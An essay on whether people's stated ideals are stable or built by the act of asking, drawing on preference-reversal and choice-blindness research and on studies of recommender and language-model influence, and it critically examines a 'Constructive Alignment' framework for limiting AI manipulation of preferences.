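Suppose a woman says in March that she would ideally read poetry for 30 minutes a day, and in April says 10 minutes. She may have a fairly stable ideal of about 20 minutes and report it with random error. Averaging her answers would then help to estimate it. But she may have had no figure in mind, or no ideal about poetry at all, until someone asked. In that case each answer is a constructed preference, and the average doesn't measure anything she wanted beforehand.

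*The Construction of Preference* (1995), a review of the evidence by the psychologist Paul Slovic, opens with a joke in which one baseball umpire calls pitches as he sees them and another says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks that preferences, too, often don't exist until someone asks about them.

When a person gives two different answers about their ideals, they may be reporting a stable ideal with some random error, or the questions may have helped to create the answers. Experiments can help to distinguish these explanations. Random error can't explain answers that shift in the same direction whenever the method of asking changes. And people with a stable view should return to it after someone gives them a false record of what they said.

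### Two bets in a Las Vegas casino

Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one such experiment at the Four Queens Casino and published it in 1973. Gamblers chose between two bets and later named the lowest price they would accept to sell each one.

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips |

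Both bets win nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. Yet they put the higher price on the long shot about 88 percent of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent put a higher price on the long shot.

If random error were the cause, people who had chosen the long shot should have contradicted themselves about as often. Judging from the figures, only about 11 percent of them did. Slovic argues that people focus on amounts of money when they name a price. They start from the 79 chips and don't adjust far enough for the poor odds, but they give the odds more weight when they choose. In a later experiment, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent when the prizes were things like restaurant dinners instead of cash.

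The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate preference reversals by adding incentives and having economists run the study, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which are present when people answer questions about their ideals.

Someone who believes in stored preferences could reply that the gamblers really preferred the safer bet and that pricing distorted their answers. The experiment can't rule this out, but it does show that two reasonable questions can give systematically different answers, and the data don't show which answer is true. Slovic expects construction mainly when options are complex or unfamiliar. An ideal feed fits that description better than a choice between tea and coffee does.

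Slovic also reviews an experiment that is closer to ideals. People chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also put a cash value on each. In 41 percent of cases, they chose the air but valued the computer more highly. Slovic suggests that choosing makes people look for reasons, and there are nobler reasons for wanting clean air. Similarly, a woman might choose an evening of poetry over one of cat videos, but give the videos more minutes when asked to divide an evening between them. If a platform has to pick one of these questions, its choice partly determines what her ideal will be.

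### Defending an answer one never gave

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that an outcome or answer differs from the one a person chose. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested it by asking 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. One was that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The form was rigged so that when people turned back to the first page, a glued-on slip bearing two of the statements had come off, leaving their original ratings beside the opposite statements.

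The researchers asked people to read aloud and explain some of these ratings. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued coherently for the view they had just rejected. Even when people had given a statement the highest or lowest possible rating, they missed about 31 percent of reversals.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, examined whether people keep the false answer. They asked 140 people at Lund University about political issues on a tablet, which moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Participants corrected 48 percent of these and accepted the rest. A week later, they rated the same issues on paper:

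| Original answer | Share now on the other side |
|---|---|
| Reversed, and the person accepted it | 41% |
| Reversed, and the person corrected it | 10% |
| Left alone | 12% |

The 41 percent overstates the effect of the trick, because people tended to accept reversals of views they held with less confidence. About 26 percent of all reversed answers were on the other side a week later, compared with 12 percent of unaltered answers. On average, reversed answers had moved about five points further on the 100-point scale than unaltered ones. The shift was larger among people who had to give reasons for the false answer than among those who only confirmed it. A second experiment with 232 people replicated these results.

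Interviews about ideals usually ask people to explain themselves. If an interviewer misstates someone's ideal and then asks why she holds it, her explanation may strengthen the mistake.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, doubt that people miss swapped choices as often as these studies suggest. Their 41 participants chose the more beautiful of two photographs, and a computer sometimes presented the rejected one as their choice. People reported 56 percent of the swaps at the time, and 92 percent when those they identified afterwards are included. Of the ten people who never spoke up during the experiment, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of it. Their pupils also widened at swaps they didn't report.

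Some people in the political studies may likewise have noticed the false answers and gone along with the experimenter. That would explain why they accepted and even argued for those answers, but it explains less well why their own written answers moved towards them a week later. However, Strandberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with faces in which the change had disappeared after a week, so lasting effects may depend on the topic.

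These experiments show that an answer can change the view it is supposed to report, but most people did not keep the false answers. None of the experiments asked about ideals. The closest evidence on ideals is the junk-food study by DeMarree and colleagues, where, within minutes, false feedback changed how much people wanted a different attitude.

### What makes an ideal worth having

An ideal that began with a question may still be worth following. Brown imagines that the lawyer first became frustrated when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself in law, so the question helped to create her wish to paint. But Brown argues that people still need to know themselves to form wishes that will make them happy. They need to know, for example, which surroundings suit them and what challenges they enjoy, and the lawyer could get these things wrong.

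The philosopher Sharon Street defends a form of metaethical constructivism in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008) and later papers. She argues that what is valuable for a person depends on what follows from that person's own evaluative attitudes, given the non-evaluative facts. On this view, this is what makes the person's judgments about her values right or wrong, and there are no further values, independent of everyone's attitudes, for her to discover. Slovic's claim has a similar name, but it is about how preferences arise, while Street's is about what makes it true that something is valuable.

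Suppose the woman with the cat videos cares about being close to her friends, who love poetry. If reading it would bring her closer to them, on Street's theory she has a reason to read it, even if this has never occurred to her. She has no such reason if her friends would just find her efforts tiresome, even if she sincerely says she does. People can therefore be mistaken about what is valuable for them, even though their own attitudes set the standard. A survey answer records one of these attitudes, and its authority depends on how it fits with the others.

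Street accepts that a perfectly consistent person who valued torture above everything else would have good reason to torture. Many philosophers reject Street's theory because of this, and they would also deny that a person's ideals are good for her just because her other attitudes support them.

### Whether the wish outranks the desire

Street distinguishes valuing something from feeling drawn to it. Someone who values an end thinks she has a reason to take the steps it requires. The woman's wish to want poetry therefore counts as valuing if she thinks it gives her some reason to open a book or ask for poems in her feed, but a passing thought that it would be nice to be a poetic type would not count.

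This distinction supports giving her wish priority over her desire for cat videos, because she formed the wish by considering that desire along with other things she cares about. The desire may be only a pull on her attention, without any judgement that the videos are worth watching. If so, it isn't an evaluative attitude in Street's sense and doesn't count against the wish.

But she may also think that laughing at cats is a good way to end a hard day. That is an evaluative attitude too, so it and her wish must each withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of the other. Street's theory doesn't give an attitude extra authority just because it is about another desire, and the same difficulty arose with Frankfurt's hierarchy.

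The wish may also come from a social norm she has absorbed. Acting on such a wish can do serious harm. A gay man who grew up among people who condemned homosexuality may sincerely wish he were attracted to women, and may report this ideal in every survey for years. A recommender that gave it priority over his desires would help enforce other people's norm against him.

Learning an ideal from others isn't enough to discredit it, though, since people learn most of their values, including good ones, that way. DeMarree and colleagues found a strong correlation between ideal attitudes and "should" attitudes, but it would arise whether people had made a norm their own or were only repeating it. On Street's theory, whether to dismiss the man's wish depends on what supports it now. If it rests on a belief that gay men can't have happy families, it loses that support when he learns otherwise. If it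 rests on a religious commitment that he still holds after thinking it over, the theory gives less reason to dismiss it.

An interviewer would have to ask both what a person likes about a desire he condemns and why he condemns it, because a single rating can't provide this information.

### Wanting something one does not yet understand

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people whose answers should change over time. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to appreciate classical music. The student can't yet hear most of what makes the music worth listening to, so she can't fully explain why she wants to appreciate it.

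Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value she will grasp only later. For now, she relies on reasons she already understands, such as pleasing her teacher or a promise of chocolate if she stays awake, but she knows these are stand-ins. Callard contrasts aspiration with ambition, in which a person pursues something whose value she already grasps, such as money or status. Someone who only wants to seem cultured can be satisfied with a few names to drop, but an aspirant would feel she was still missing something.

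Callard's account adds a third explanation for an unstable answer, which is that the person is still learning to value the thing she was asked about. If the woman says in March that she wants to appreciate poetry because it moves her friends, and a year later that she loves how one word can change a line, her first answer was incomplete but not wrong. The question also need not have produced her later answer. A researcher who measured only the correlation between the two answers might mistake her progress for noise.

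The woman's goal is sincere, but her ratings of individual poems may be a poor guide for a recommender, because she can't yet tell which ones she will come to love. She may need a teacher's or editor's selection at first. But a platform could misuse this idea by treating every complaint as proof that she hasn't yet learned to appreciate what it offers. Callard's aspirant does much of the work of changing herself. If the woman never opens a poem unless the feed shows her one, there is less reason to think the platform is helping her with a project of her own.

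### When the questioner supplies the answer

Recommenders influence the opinions they collect. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003), Dan Cosley and colleagues had MovieLens users re-rate films while the site displayed a predicted rating. Users tended to rate towards the prediction, even when the researchers had deliberately made it too high or too low. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues found a similar effect on ratings of television programmes people had just watched. The effect depended on how reliable viewers thought the recommender was.

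Recommendations can also change what people expect of something they haven't tried. In a field experiment on MovieLens, Guy Aridor and colleagues randomly varied which films the site recommended and asked members about films they hadn't seen. They report in *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* that recommending a film changed members' beliefs about it and made them more likely to watch it, beyond the effect of drawing their attention to it. This may be useful information rather than manipulation, but a member who then says she would ideally watch the film is partly repeating the site's recommendation.

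Language models can have this effect through the words they offer. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected what they wrote and shifted their opinions in a survey afterwards. An interviewing model that drafts a statement of someone's values for her to approve could influence her in a similar way, although she can reject the draft.

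These experiments measured ratings, expectations and opinions soon after the influence. To find out whether a question has changed an ideal, researchers would have to ask again later, without the influence. In an invented example, a chatbot asks the woman how long she would ideally read poetry each day and mentions that people like her often say 40 minutes. Without this remark, she would give her current ideal of 20 minutes. The remark moves her answer 30 percent of the way towards 40, to 26 minutes.

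| Interview | If her ideal stays at 20 | If she adopts each answer as her ideal |
|---|---|---|
| First, with the remark | 26 | 26 |
| Second, with the remark | 26 | 30.2 |
| Third, with the remark | 26 | 33.1 |
| Fourth, without it | 20 | 33.1 |

The researchers couldn't tell from the first interview whether asking had uncovered an ideal or helped to create it, but they could tell by the fourth. They would also need a randomly chosen group that never saw the remark, since ideals can change for other reasons.

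Not all influence of this kind is bad. Slovic describes a proposal that designers of surveys about the value of the environment should work as architects rather than archaeologists, openly helping respondents to build a defensible view. He also discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that if doctors help to construct their patients' preferences by explaining the options, they should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. Brown, who wants recommendations to come with explanations, also welcomes recommendations that prompt people to question who they are. He cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting things with lesbian or bisexual themes.

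### Endorsement from the final state

If AI systems inevitably influence what people want, designers need a way to tell which influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose making changes in people's preferences part of what an AI system has to manage. At each step in their model, the system's actions and the design of the interaction affect the world and the person's beliefs and preferences. The preferences are layered, from momentary wants to lasting values.

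The system tries to improve the person's estimated wellbeing, but only through policies that meet certain conditions. One is reflective endorsement:

D(τ; θ_T) < ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, and D is how dissatisfied she is when she looks back. D is high if she would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. Judging events afterward has a clear advantage when they are unpleasant at the time but worthwhile later, as when a writing coach makes a student redo her first paragraph.

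The obvious objection is that the system helps to produce the preferences used to judge it. Suppose one feed gradually introduces the woman to poems until she loves them. Another never shows her a poem, but its cat videos are so good that she forgets she wanted anything else. She ends up pleased either way, so both feeds meet the condition equally well.

Kanwal and Tran recognise the risk of manipulation and add four safeguards:

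- **Bounded influence:** the system may not move her preferences too far from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system should not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
- **Inner coherence:** conflict between the layers of her preferences must stay below a limit.
- **Empowerment:** the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

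### Testing the safeguards on two feeds

The paper reports no experiments, but a hypothetical calculation shows how the limit on total influence would treat the two feeds. Suppose the woman's wish for poetry starts at 20 on a 100-point scale and would stay there under the baseline. The poetry feed raises it by two points a month, and the cat feed lowers it by two. After ten months, the wish is at 40 with the poetry feed and at zero with the cat feed. The limit applies to the sum of the monthly distances from the baseline, which is 2 + 4 + … + 20 = 110 for both feeds. Because this measure ignores direction, a limit of 100 would forbid both feeds and a limit of 120 would allow both.

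A second limit is meant to control the speed of change, but as written it caps the distance from the baseline at any one time. With a cap of five points, both feeds would break the limit in the third month, even though they change her wish slowly. A feed that cut her wish by five points overnight and then left it there would stay within it.

The result also depends on the baseline. If the designers use the platform's existing feed as the baseline, and that feed already weakens her wish by two points a month, the cat feed counts as having no influence. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing course involves harm such as addiction. They leave open which baseline to use, what limits to set, and how to measure endorsement.

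Requiring epistemic integrity would keep the cat feed from showing her the false claim that people like her never enjoy poetry. But the feed could also weaken her wish for poetry without any false claim, by leaving poems out. Requiring inner coherence may even justify this, because her wish conflicts with her taste for cat videos, and removing the wish ends the conflict as effectively as developing a taste for poetry.

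Empowerment offers the best protection, because the cat feed narrows what she is able to want. But Kanwal and Tran describe this safeguard only in words, while they give the others formal limits. It also weakens as the system becomes more confident in its estimate of her preferences, and that confidence may be justified if the system has spent ten months making her preferences simpler.

One remedy is to consult her earlier preferences too. At the start she wished for poetry, so she would have approved of the poetry feed and objected to the cat feed. Kanwal and Tran discuss a stricter criterion from Micah Carroll and others, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences in the model. They object that it may often recommend doing nothing, since doing nothing always meets the criterion.

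Even a check at only the start and the end would block some good changes. The gay man who comes to accept himself, for example, would have refused at the start. Letting his later self decide would allow that change, but the same rule would also allow the cat feed. The formula doesn't determine which self to trust. That depends on how the change came about, including whether he had accurate information and contact with people outside the system.

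The check works better for the woman who wants poetry, although she can approve only a rough outline of the person she will become. The platform could ask her every few months whether she still wants to continue, and keep cat videos easy to find. It should also let someone else ask the question, because a platform that writes the survey can influence her answer as well as her taste.
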